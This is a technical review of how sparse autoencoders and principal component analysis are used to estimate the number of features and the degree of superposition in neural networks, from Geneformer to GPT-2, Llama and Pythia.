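Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 30 million individual cells. Its input is a list of a cell's genes ranked by activity, much as a language model's input is a list of words. It has 18 layers with 1,152 dimensions each. For each layer, Kendiukhov trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,608 latents on a million activation vectors. These were TopK autoencoders, which keep only the strongest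 latents on each input, here 32, and set the rest to zero, so they need no sparsity penalty.

Kendiukhov compared the directions of the 82,525 latents that responded to at least one held-out input with the 50 leading axes from a singular value decomposition of the same layer. These axes are the principal components if the analysis first subtracts the mean activation. Only 189 latents, or 0.2%, had a cosine above 0.7 with any axis. The autoencoders explained 77% to 85% of the variance, depending on the layer, while the 50 axes explained 31% to 38%.

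Kendiukhov also checked the 20 genes that activated each latent most for known groups, such as the genes of one metabolic pathway. At least one group was overrepresented for 52.5% of the unaligned latents, but only 14.3% of the aligned ones. Kendiukhov concludes that 99.8% of the features are invisible to singular value decomposition, and that Geneformer uses "massive superposition" to represent at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions.

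But the 82,525 latents come from 18 separate activation spaces, one per layer. Each layer has about 4,585 latents, or four per dimension, a ratio Kendiukhov set before training. The same procedure on scGPT, a cell model with 12 layers of 512 dimensions, gave 24,527 latents, again about four per dimension. Only 2% to 3% of Geneformer's latents closely matched one in the next layer, so the layers may well represent different features, in which case no single layer has to hold them all.

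The alignment test also makes a high percentage of unaligned latents almost inevitable. There are 50 axes per layer, or 900 in total, so if every axis matched exactly one latent, 98.9% of the latents would still count as unaligned. A direction can also fail the test while lying within the span of a layer's 50 axes. An equal mixture of three axes, for example, has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of them.

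In 1,152 dimensions, a random direction's typical cosine with a fixed axis is 1/√1,152, or about 0.03, and the largest of its cosines with 50 axes is typically about 0.07. The chance that any of them exceeds 0.7 is below 10⁻¹⁶⁰. The 189 aligned latents are therefore far more than chance would produce, but the other 82,336 fell below 0.7, as directions unrelated to the axes would.

Features that aren't in superposition can fail the test just as badly. Suppose a layer has exactly 1,152 features with perpendicular directions, equal variances and no correlations. Principal component analysis can't separate features of equal variance, so its axes depend on random variation in the sample, and their cosines with the features are typically 0.03. All the features would count as invisible, although none overlap. Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition requires overlapping directions, so it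 would exclude this layer.

The same example explains the difference in explained variance. If 32 of the 1,152 features are active on each input, a dictionary with the right directions explains all the variance with 32 latents at a time, while any 50 fixed axes explain 4.3%. This gap is much wider than Geneformer's, even though the example has no superposition. The dictionary has an advantage because, like the local subspaces fitted to GPT-2, it can use different directions for each input. Geneformer's result suggests that its activations are close to sparse sums of directions from some set, but that set need not contain more than 1,152 directions.

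Kendiukhov also describes the fact that the latents are nearly perpendicular as a geometric signature of superposition. Within a layer, the average absolute cosine between two latents was 0.033 to 0.040. For random directions in 1,152 dimensions it would be 0.024, so the latents of an untrained dictionary would be even closer to perpendicular.

The annotation rates are better evidence that the dictionary finds something that individual high-variance axes miss. A fairer comparison would apply the same gene test to those axes and to random directions, since genes that are active together might produce some matches in any direction. Kendiukhov also tested whether 50 annotated latents in one Geneformer layer affect the model's predictions. Setting a latent to zero changed predictions for genes in its annotated group by a median of 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes. In scGPT the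 factor was 0.98, so the effect was not specific to the annotated genes, possibly because that experiment had to use placeholder values for gene activity.

### Component counts in language models

Fifty axes is an arbitrary cutoff, and results from language models show how much such a choice matters. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) recorded activations at nouns, verbs and adjectives in English sentences, using the residual stream, the running total to which every part of a transformer adds its output. They then counted the principal components needed to explain 50%, 70% and 90% of the variance. The table gives the three counts in that order for seven of their 16 models.

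| Model | Dimensions | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 768 | 123 / 244 / 461 | 100 / 212 / 451 | 88 / 192 / 446 |
| GPT-2-Small | 768 | 37 / 152 / 402 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 184 / 399 / 835 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 9 / 50 / 452 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 216 / 505 / 1,129 | 8 / 130 / 794 | 11 / 70 / 611 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 391 / 865 / 1,952 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 96 / 517 / 1,925 |
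| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 404 / 833 / 1,772 | 310 / 896 / 2,279 | 41 / 299 / 1,550 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 373 / 789 / 1,722 | 240 / 727 / 2,051 | 35 / 187 / 1,119 |

The threshold can change which layer appears to have more dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the middle layer needs fewer components than the first to reach 50% of the variance, but more to reach 90%. The middle layer's variance is more concentrated in the leading components but has a longer tail.

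The counts of one coincide with outlier dimensions like those described earlier. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest activations reach about 8,000, while Llama's stay below about 40. A count of one doesn't mean that the layer represents only one feature. A linear classifier using activations from the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B identified a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, with 97% accuracy. Another identified the word's base form with 87% accuracy in a dataset with 7,848 base forms.

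Li and Subramani caution that the classifiers for base forms may largely have memorised individual words, since they also did well when each word had a random label. But memorising words still requires activations that differ from word to word, and a single component could hardly separate thousands of words. The classifiers must have relied on the components that share the last 10% of the variance.

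### Attention outputs and dead latents

A spectrum can still be useful for training a dictionary. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared the residual stream with the outputs of the two kinds of block that write to it. Attention blocks move information between words, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each word's activations separately.

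Their measure of dimensionality is the effective rank. If σⱼ is the square root of the j-th eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, and pⱼ is σⱼ divided by the sum of all the σ's, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ).

The effective rank uses the square roots of the eigenvalues, which are more equal than the eigenvalues themselves, so small ones count for more than in the participation ratio. For eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 2.83 and the participation ratio is 2. The middle of Llama's residual stream has an effective rank of about 3,600 out of 4,096, although 240 components explained half the variance in Li and Subramani's data.

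Wang and colleagues found effective ranks of around 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3-4B, where the residual stream had an effective rank of 990, below the 1,122 of the attention outputs.

They also tested how many principal components Llama needs for its predictions. Removing an attention block's output made the predictions worse, and restoring only the leading 39% of its components undid 99% of the damage. The same recovery took 95% of the components for MLP outputs and 97% for the residual stream. So most low-variance directions in attention outputs contribute little to Llama's predictions, at least on the texts tested.

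The low rank arises partly from how attention blocks combine their results. A block has many heads, and a learned matrix, the output projection, maps their combined results into the residual stream. Together the heads have just enough dimensions to fill the stream, so any overlap between the directions they write to leaves part of it unfilled. If two heads write to 128 dimensions each and share 20 of them, together they cover 236 instead of 256. Wang and colleagues separated the heads' variance from the projection's scaling. They found that the projection shrank the weakest directions further and accounted for most of the fall at the end of the spectrum.

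Sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs tend to have many dead latents, which Wang and colleagues define as latents that never activate over 10 million tokens. The table gives their results for autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on Llama-3.1-8B activations, where layers are numbered from zero.

| Activations | Effective rank | Dead with 32 active at once | Dead with 128 active at once |
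|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 7 | 2,351 | 90% | 57% |
| Attention output, layer 15 | 2,506 | 80% | 26% |
| Attention output, layer 23 | 2,654 | 70% | 39% |
| Residual stream, layer 7 | 3,664 | 7% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 3,611 | 46% | 0.1% |
| Residual stream, layer 23 | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Low effective rank tends to accompany more dead latents, but other factors also affect how many latents are dead. The three residual layers have nearly equal effective ranks, yet with 32 active latents, the share of dead latents ranges from 0.3% to 46%.

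A likely explanation is that many latents start out pointing mostly in directions along which the activations vary little. Latents have random directions before training, and in 4,096 dimensions a random direction has on average only 19% of its squared length in any given 768 dimensions. If most of the variance lies in those 768, many latents respond weakly at first and rarely rank among the strongest few. Ordinary TopK training updates only those few, so the others may never improve. Wang and colleagues regard the causal mechanism as unresolved and mention competition between latents as another possibility.

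One remedy for dead latents is to project the latents' random starting directions onto the leading 768 singular axes. Training can then move them anywhere. With 32,768 latents and 50 active at once, this reduced the number of dead latents in the middle layer's attention output from about 16,100 to four. Projecting onto a random subspace of the same size made the results worse, so the choice of axes matters.

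The method barely helped in the residual stream, where the variance is already spread widely, and it left about 5,300 latents dead in layer 7's attention output. It also did little when training began with many active latents and gradually reduced their number. For a dictionary with a million latents, Wang and colleagues also had to use a different optimiser, which updates only the latents that have just been active. Together, the method and the new optimiser cut the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%.

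The activations were the same before and after the repair, so the number of live latents depended on the training method. The original dead latents therefore don't show that attention outputs contain few features. In the dictionary with 32,768 latents, the repair almost doubled the number of live latents but reduced the reconstruction error by only 5%. The spectrum was useful for choosing where the latents should start, which requires no estimate of how many features there are.

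### When a wider dictionary doesn't help

If a layer has more features than neurons, a dictionary with more latents than neurons should usually reconstruct its activations better than a smaller one. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) tested this on a transformer that forecasts time series, such as hourly temperatures. It trained sparse autoencoders on the neurons of the model's feed-forward block (MLP), with 0.5, 1 and 4 times as many latents as neurons. Widening the dictionary brought almost no benefit, even though a separate test confirmed that the model uses these neurons.

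This counts against extensive superposition in that block and is a counterexample to the assumption that every transformer needs it. Forecasting may require fewer features than language does. But this conclusion holds only if the autoencoders would have found any extra features. Most of the additional latents could have died, as they did for attention outputs, or the features could have been too rare to appear often in the training sample of at most a million vectors.

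The opposite result would also be ambiguous, because a wider dictionary has more directions to choose from and can reconstruct almost any data a little better, including noise. A stronger test for superposition would compare a wide dictionary with one limited to m perpendicular directions, with the same number of active latents per input. For Geneformer, that would mean comparing 4,608 unrestricted latents with 1,152 perpendicular ones, with 32 active in each. If the perpendicular dictionary did equally well, the activations would give no reason to assume overlapping features. If it did much worse, and the gap was larger than for Gaussian noise with the same covariance matrix, that would be evidence for more than m useful directions, but it wouldn't show how many there are.

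Agreement between the methods can also be misleading. Principal components match the features when the features are uncorrelated, have perpendicular directions and differ in variance. But a component can also match one dominant feature while thousands of weaker ones share the other dimensions. A dictionary should find the dominant feature's direction too, and we would learn nothing about the weaker features from the two methods agreeing on it.

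## Does the size of a sparse dictionary count the network's features?

If a layer's activations are sparse sums of n feature directions, a dictionary with fewer than n latents must miss or merge some features, and one with more than n has more latents than it needs. One might therefore find n by training dictionaries of many widths and looking for the point where extra latents stop being useful. Researchers tried this in 2022, first on synthetic data with a known number of features and then on a small language model.

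### The search for the right width

The synthetic data had 512 features, each with a random direction in 256 dimensions, and about five features were active on each input. A dictionary's score was the average cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest learned one. With a suitable sparsity penalty, dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as true features recovered almost all the true directions.

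That score requires the true directions, so they looked for signs of the right width that can be measured without them. One was dead latents, which hardly ever appeared unless the dictionary had more latents than there were features or the penalty was too strong. Another was a range of penalties over which the reconstruction error barely changed, which should exist only if the dictionary is wide enough. They also compared dictionaries of different widths. Two dictionaries that both contain all the true directions should be similar, while two that are too narrow may mix features in different ways. A dictionary's average similarity to wider ones should therefore peak when it has n latents.

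Comparing dictionaries of different widths had a weakness even on synthetic data. A dictionary that is too narrow may learn only the most common features, which wider dictionaries also contain, rather than mixing features together. In the published plot, agreement seems to be highest at about half the true width, as we would expect from Peng and colleagues' theorem about undersized dictionaries. Agreement with wider dictionaries therefore doesn't show that a dictionary is complete.

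The language model had 31 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and the signs were inconsistent. No latents died even in the widest dictionary, which had 102,400 latents, so by this test the model had more than 100,000 features. The loss dropped sharply at around 1,000 latents and was fairly flat at around 32,000, without a clear optimum. The average similarity between dictionaries of different widths never rose above about 0.4. The researchers asked readers to take the 100,000 figure with "a very heavy pinch of salt", and later suspected that they had badly undertrained the dictionaries.

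### Millions of latents and no step

Dictionaries soon became far wider. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained one with about 34 million on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose both widths in advance, so neither is an estimate of n.

The number of live latents isn't an estimate of the feature count either because, as with attention outputs, it depends heavily on the training method. Gao and colleagues report that only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive, compared with 93% of the 16 million. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their own dictionaries died. They prevented most of these deaths by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and training dead latents to predict the remaining error.

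They also fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of dictionaries of many widths on GPT-4 activations. With 32 latents active at a time, it comes to about

error ≈ 0.20 + 1.49 J^(−0.163),

where J is the number of latents, and always guessing the average activation would give an error of 1. Every doubling of the width removes about 11% of the second term. The formula is smooth, with no step to mark the true number of features.

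A finite number of features need not produce a visible step. Suppose a dictionary learns features perfectly, in order of decreasing variance, and the variance of the i-th feature is proportional to 1/i^1.163. After it has learned J of n features, the remaining error is very nearly proportional to J^(−0.163) − n^(−0.163), a power law minus a constant, which reaches zero at J = n. With the coefficient from the GPT-4 fit, the subtracted constant is about 0.07 for 100 million features and 0.05 for a billion. Noise that the dictionary can't capture would add another constant, and the fit gives only the difference between the two. A net constant of 0.20 could therefore mean 100 million features and a noise level of 0.27, or a billion features and a noise level of 0.25.

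### What the constant may contain

Gao and colleagues suggest that the constant may come from other kinds of structure in the activations, with unstructured noise as the extreme case. Widening a dictionary barely reduces the error on noise. Shi and colleagues cite their control on Gaussian data, where the error fell with an exponent of only about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2 activations. The activations are therefore far from pure noise, but they could still contain enough of it to account for the constant.

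Part of the constant also depends on how many latents the experimenter allows to be active. In the fitted formula, it falls from 0.20 with 32 active latents to 0.16 with 512, so it can't simply be the amount of activation that no dictionary could reconstruct.

Engels and colleagues (2025) found a similar constant in Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. Their formula, as Shi and colleagues quote it, gives the share of variance left unexplained as 31% at 16,000 latents and 22% at a million. It levels off at 18.6%, an extrapolation beyond the widths they measured.

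Engels and colleagues then tried to predict the error from the original activations. Linear predictions of the error vector reached an average R² between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the dictionary, and predictions of the error's squared length reached 0.70 to 0.95. Larger dictionaries also had high error on largely the same texts as smaller ones. So the error isn't all random noise, although predictable error need not consist of features. They suggest that it combines features the dictionary has not learned, a dense component that no sparse dictionary can represent well, and errors that the autoencoder itself introduces. A variable represented along a curve could also keep taking up more latents as the dictionary grows.

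The part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct affects the network's behaviour. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent dictionary, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on a common measure that compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure.

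### One feature, several latents

A wider dictionary often replaces one latent with several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. The new latents may correspond to finer features in the model, but splitting can also lower the training loss when no finer features exist. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) in which the data came from two round Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two. Two latents can represent the cluster centres, but extra latents can fit some of the random scatter around them.

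Makelov and colleagues also found splitting in GPT-2 small. In a task about who receives an object in a sentence, a single yes-or-no property of word position was spread over at least ten latents. These latents activated on small, mostly separate groups of prompts, and the groups had no obvious meaning. Someone counting latents would count this one property at least ten times, unless the model treats those groups differently. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that it does.

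Absorption is harder to notice, because it can leave the number of latents correct. Suppose "animal" is active alone on 10% of inputs and together with "dog" on another 5%, and "dog" is never active alone. Both features have value 1 when active, and their directions are perpendicular. A dictionary with one latent per feature has an average sparsity penalty of 0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.20. If the second latent's direction is instead the sum of both feature directions, and the first latent is inactive whenever "dog" is active, the reconstruction is still perfect. The penalty falls to 0.15, or to about 0.17 if all learned directions must have length 1. Training can therefore favour a latent for "animals other than dogs" over one for "animal".

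Chanin and colleagues (2025), who worked out this mechanism, found an example in Gemma-2-2B. One latent responded to most words beginning with S but not to "short". A second latent carried the first-letter information for that word. Removing the second latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter by more than 6 logits (the scores from which a model computes its output probabilities), while no other latent had an effect larger than 0.5. Average absorption rates across many dictionaries reached about 35% and were higher in wider dictionaries, but they depend on hand-set thresholds and cover only first letters.

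Narrow dictionaries tend to do the opposite and merge correlated features into one latent. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging, and it happens because merging lowers the error when there are too few latents to represent each feature separately. In a benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries, which Shi and colleagues review, no width avoided both problems. Widening from about 4,000 latents to 65,000 improved reconstruction for every type of sparse autoencoder, but increased absorption for every type except one.

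### Latents that change with width and seed

In *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues asked whether latents could be basic units that are complete and indivisible. In one of two tests that Shi and colleagues summarise, Leask's team moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Adding the latents that had no close counterpart there reduced the squared error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete.

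Leask and colleagues also treated the 49,152 learned directions of a GPT-2 dictionary as data and trained a second sparse autoencoder on them, with only 2,304 latents. The second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance of the original directions, using about four latents for each. The best four of 2,304 random directions in 768 dimensions would capture only about 5% of a random vector, so many of the original latents seem to share components. Leask and colleagues interpret these latents as combinations of simpler concepts. But 45% of the variance remains unexplained, and the test used only the dictionary's weights, so it doesn't establish which level of description the model uses.

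The random seed, which sets a dictionary's starting values, also affects which latents the dictionary learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that dictionaries for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their seed shared as few as 30% of their latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as the reason for asking which latents can be trusted. But Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of the latents in a dictionary with only 3,072.

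Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed measurements, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents each on the same GPT-2 layer, changing only the seed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The table gives their results for several types of dictionary of the same width.

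| Dictionary type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

Counting only the stable latents would give about 13,300 for the ReLU dictionary and 8,200 for the widest-ranging TopK setting, from the same activations. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens in the main setting.

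Pooling the latents from all runs doesn't give a definite count either. If every run has about 1,600 unstable latents and each reappears in at most four others, 96 runs contain at least 30,000 different unstable directions, and more runs would add more. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these directions concentrate in a subspace that recurs across runs, and they suggest that runs with different seeds learn different directions within it. The subspace is still large, with an effective rank of about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable latents.

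A synthetic test with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane, shows how this could happen. Dictionaries almost always recovered the other 80 features, but their latents for the crowded plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Those 20 features were real, so a latent can be unstable even when there are real features to find. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a language model has this cause.

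### Which latents recur?

In GPT-2, removing a group of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The ratio was meant to allow for unstable latents being active less often. According to automatically generated descriptions, unstable latents often responded to fragments of spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or topics. Since the unstable latents are rarely active, a count weighted by how often each latent is active might depend less on the seed.

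Lim and colleagues looked for a way to identify stable latents, which recur across training runs, without training many dictionaries. At each of three sparsity levels, they trained three dictionaries of 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m, a small language model. About 64% of latents recurred in all three runs when 64 were active at once, 56% when 128 were, and only 3% when 256 were. With 256 active, 21% of latents activated often enough to analyse, and about 16% of those were stable.

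The best single predictor of stability was how close a latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because every run should be forced to find isolated directions. Matched latents were active on the same words, with a median correlation of 0.90, so chance matches with nearby directions don't explain the result.

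This finding complicates counting. Crowded regions may contain many important, closely related features, but they are also where the pieces of a split feature would be. If training splits a feature the same way every time, all the pieces will be stable, so a latent can recur in every run without being a separate feature.

### Random models and random dictionaries

To check whether latents reveal anything about a trained model, researchers can train a dictionary on the same architecture with random weights. Heap and colleagues (2025) showed that such dictionaries can produce latents with plausible automatic descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this for GPT-2, but found that the share of reproducible latents fell sharply in the random model. Counting describable latents would therefore yield many "features" even in a network that had learned nothing, but counting only reproducible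 latents would not.

Models trained on chess games allow a stricter version of this control, because the state of the board is known. Shi and colleagues report that the best dictionaries scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board from their latents, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries trained on a random model. At least in this setting, the latents depended on what the model had learned.

Another control keeps the trained model but limits what the dictionary can learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary dictionaries with ones whose encoder or decoder stayed at its random starting values. In another version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. These controls scored up to 0.87 for automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. On a test of editing facts, they scored 0.73,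 compared with 0.72. So interpretable latents are weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own directions.

The controls still learned a good deal, however. Whichever part was not frozen was trained as usual, and a cosine of 0.8 still lets a direction that starts perpendicular to a feature turn until its cosine with that feature is 0.6, far above what chance would produce in thousands of dimensions. Frozen decoders did markedly worse than trained ones on a harder test of whether changing a few latents could control the model's choice of a name in a sentence.

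With synthetic data, the features a dictionary should find are known in advance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and gave every dictionary 3,200 latents. Shi and colleagues report that when all features were equally common, two popular types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Yet on the same kind of data, the TopK type recovered 99.9% of the directions, and the Matryoshka type, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, recovered 0.03%, or one direction. When some features were much more common than others, recovery ranged from 7% to 43%. All these dictionaries had the correct width, and neither width nor explained variance showed which of them had found the features.

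### What would make a defensible lower bound?

None of this refutes superposition. The absorption example has two features with perpendicular directions and no superposition, so the failure comes from the dictionary's training objective. A network could still store millions of features in directions that current dictionaries fail to identify.

Dictionaries are still useful for finding features. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to flaws in computer code, flattery and deception, and forcing selected latents to be active changed the model's output in the expected ways. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the latents that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, the new dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones, so favouring reproducible latents need not reduce accuracy much.

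These results don't establish a minimum number of features, because every run used the same width, the same autoencoder type and the same texts in the same order. In the main GPT-2 experiment, the 52% of latents that were stable come to about 8,600 directions in 768 dimensions, or 11 per dimension. A defensible minimum would include only those that also recur when the width, autoencoder type, texts and text order all change.

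A feature count based on a sparse dictionary would then have to exclude duplicates. Two latents should count separately only if the network uses them differently, which researchers could test by changing each one and comparing the effects on later layers. Otherwise, a single property split across ten latents would count as ten features. Running the whole procedure on a random network and on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the activations would show how many latents it counts when there are no learned features.

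Finally, the bound requires a test of whether the activations contain each listed feature. The packing degree includes such a test, but applying it directly to latents is circular, because a latent's value is defined as the encoder's output and the encoder therefore always reads it perfectly. The test must use feature values that come from outside the dictionary.

Even then, the result would be a minimum for features that appear in the sampled inputs, and it could be far below the true number. In the chess models, single latents from the best dictionaries scored 0.48 on average at identifying known properties of the board, while linear classifiers trained for each property scored 0.98 on the same activations.

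## Does weighting features by use give a more stable number?

Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed disagree most about rarely active latents, so a count that gives those latents little weight might vary less. Bereska and colleagues proposed one in December 2025. They add up each latent's activations over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives latent i a share pᵢ. They then calculate the entropy of the shares, which is high when many latents have similar shares:

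H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The effective number of features is F = exp(H), and the degree of superposition is F/m. If four latents have equal shares, H is ln 4 and F is 4. If the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, H is 0.94 and F is 2.56. In a layer with two neurons, the degree of superposition is 2 in the first case and 1.28 in the second.

F has the same formula as the effective rank, but uses the latents' shares instead of the square roots of the eigenvalues. It can therefore exceed m, and its maximum is the number of live latents.

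### Effective numbers of species

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species, because many species are rare and the true number is unknown. They often use Hill numbers, which *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* defines as

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)),

where pᵢ is now the share of species i in the community and q is the order. A Hill number of 50 means that the community is as diverse, by that measure, as one with 50 equally common species.

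Order 0 is the plain count of species. At order 1 the formula is undefined, but its limit is the exponential of the entropy, which is F. Order 2 is 1/Σpᵢ², the participation ratio. For a covariance matrix, pᵢ is each eigenvalue's share of the variance.

Suppose ten latents each have 9% of the total activation, and many rare latents share the remaining 10% equally. The table gives the three Hill numbers.

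| Rare latents | Order 0 (plain count) | Order 1 (F) | Order 2 (participation ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 21.9 | 12.3 |
| 10,000 | 10,010 | 27.6 | 12.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,010 | 43.8 | 12.3 |

Increasing the number of rare latents a thousandfold only doubles F and barely changes the participation ratio. *The community ecology perspective of omics data* recommends orders above 1 for molecular data, partly because data processing choices mostly affect rare types. The same argument applies to dictionaries, where the training method strongly affects the rare latents. But if most of a network's features are rare, the number is stable because it leaves most of them out.

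### Tests with known features

Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks to compress 20 features into five neurons. The features ranged from almost always active to almost never active. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 40 latents on each network's activations and calculated F/m. These values correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the networks' weights.

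However, correlation doesn't depend on scale. If F were always twice the correct value, it would still have a correlation of 1 with it. The test is therefore good evidence that F can rank networks, but weaker evidence that F equals the number of features.

In another test, Bereska and colleagues varied the dictionary width from 32 to 1,024 latents. The network had 64 hidden neurons and learned three tasks. Each input had 12 bits and a marker that selected four of them, and the network had to decide whether an odd number of those four were 1. When the sparsity penalty had a weight of at least 0.1, F levelled off as the dictionary widened. With a weight of 0.01, F kept growing, which they attribute to feature splitting. A weight of 10 suppressed the features.

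F may level off at the wrong value, because a penalty strong enough to prevent splitting may also prevent weak features from getting a latent. A weight of 0.1 also doesn't carry over to other networks. If all activations were ten times larger, the squared error would grow a hundredfold but the sum of latent activations only tenfold, so the penalty would need ten times the weight to have the same effect. Bereska and colleagues accept that F depends on the dictionary's settings and recommend using it mainly to compare networks measured in the same way.

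### Measurements on trained networks

The largest network they measured was Pythia-70M, whose layers have 512 dimensions. They used existing dictionaries with 32,768 latents. In one of the early MLP blocks, about 21,000 latents were active at some point, and F was 5,600, or 11 per dimension. Elsewhere the paper gives a peak of 10,000 for the same block, or about 20 per dimension.

F rose in the early layers, fell in the middle ones, and rose again before a final drop. Bereska and colleagues compare this to the peak in intrinsic dimensionality that researchers have found in middle layers. F was highest for MLP outputs and lowest for attention outputs. Dictionaries trained on attention outputs tend to have many dead latents, so the difference may partly come from how the dictionaries were trained.

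They also measured F during grokking, when a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to generalise. Their network learned to add numbers modulo 53, and F dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. Over all of training, F correlated at 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, another measure of a model's complexity. But this was a single run, and two quantities that both fall during training will be correlated even if they have little to do with each other.

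Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced F by up to half. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature then has to occupy several neurons, leaving room for fewer features. But accuracy also fell, so the networks may simply have learned less.

Their main experiments concerned adversarial training, in which a network also learns from inputs altered to make it fail. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such inputs. If so, adversarial training should reduce superposition. F rose by up to 100% when an image classifier had only two classes to distinguish, and fell by up to 60% when it had ten. Wide networks tended to gain effective features and narrow ones to lose them.

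F is meant for relative comparisons like these, but using the same penalty weight for every network doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If adversarial training changes the overall size of the activations, the same weight has a stronger or weaker effect, and F can change without any change in the features.

### Is F the number of neurons required?

Bereska and colleagues describe F as the minimum number of neurons that could encode the features without interference. They base this on Shannon's source coding theorem, which gives the average number of bits needed per symbol when a source sends one symbol at a time. A layer, however, can have many latents active at once. Also, pᵢ in the theorem is the probability of symbol i, whereas a latent's share of the total activation isn't the probability of any event.

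F can be too low. Suppose the four latents with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% correspond to four features that vary independently. F is 2.56, and by that count three neurons would be enough. But four perpendicular directions need four dimensions, so avoiding all overlap takes four neurons, however unequal the shares are.

If a little interference is acceptable, the required width depends on how many features are active together, which the shares don't measure. A thousand features with equal shares have an F of 1,000 whether they are all active on every input or only one is active at a time. Guo and colleagues found that their toy networks gave every feature a sizeable direction once the width passed a critical value proportional to k ln(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the average number active. For 10,000 features with 50 active, this is about 265 times a constant of order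 one, whereas F would be 10,000 if a dictionary recovered all the features and they were used equally. These networks have interference, so they don't refute the claim in its strict form, but they show that a layer can work well with far fewer than F neurons.

The best evidence for taking F literally comes from small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. Bereska and colleagues measured an F of about 12 for reversing and 10 for sorting. When they compressed the networks, performance held up until the number of dimensions fell to about F. They suggest this is because the features in these tasks aren't sparse. If the features are also used about equally, F should roughly match both the number of features and the number of dimensions needed. We can't assume this for the sparse features of a language model.

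The entropy of the shares also differs from the amount of information in the activations. Suppose two latents turn on and off independently and are equally strong when on. Describing their state takes 2 bits per input if each is on half the time, an average of at least 0.16 bits if each is on 1% of the time, and 0 bits if both are always on. In all three cases, each latent's share is one half, so F is 2.

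A latent that is always on can also distort F considerably. If a thousand latents have equal shares and we add one that takes half of the new total, F falls from 1,000 to 63. This contradicts a property Bereska and colleagues list for their measure, that adding a feature always increases the count.

### Splitting and seeds

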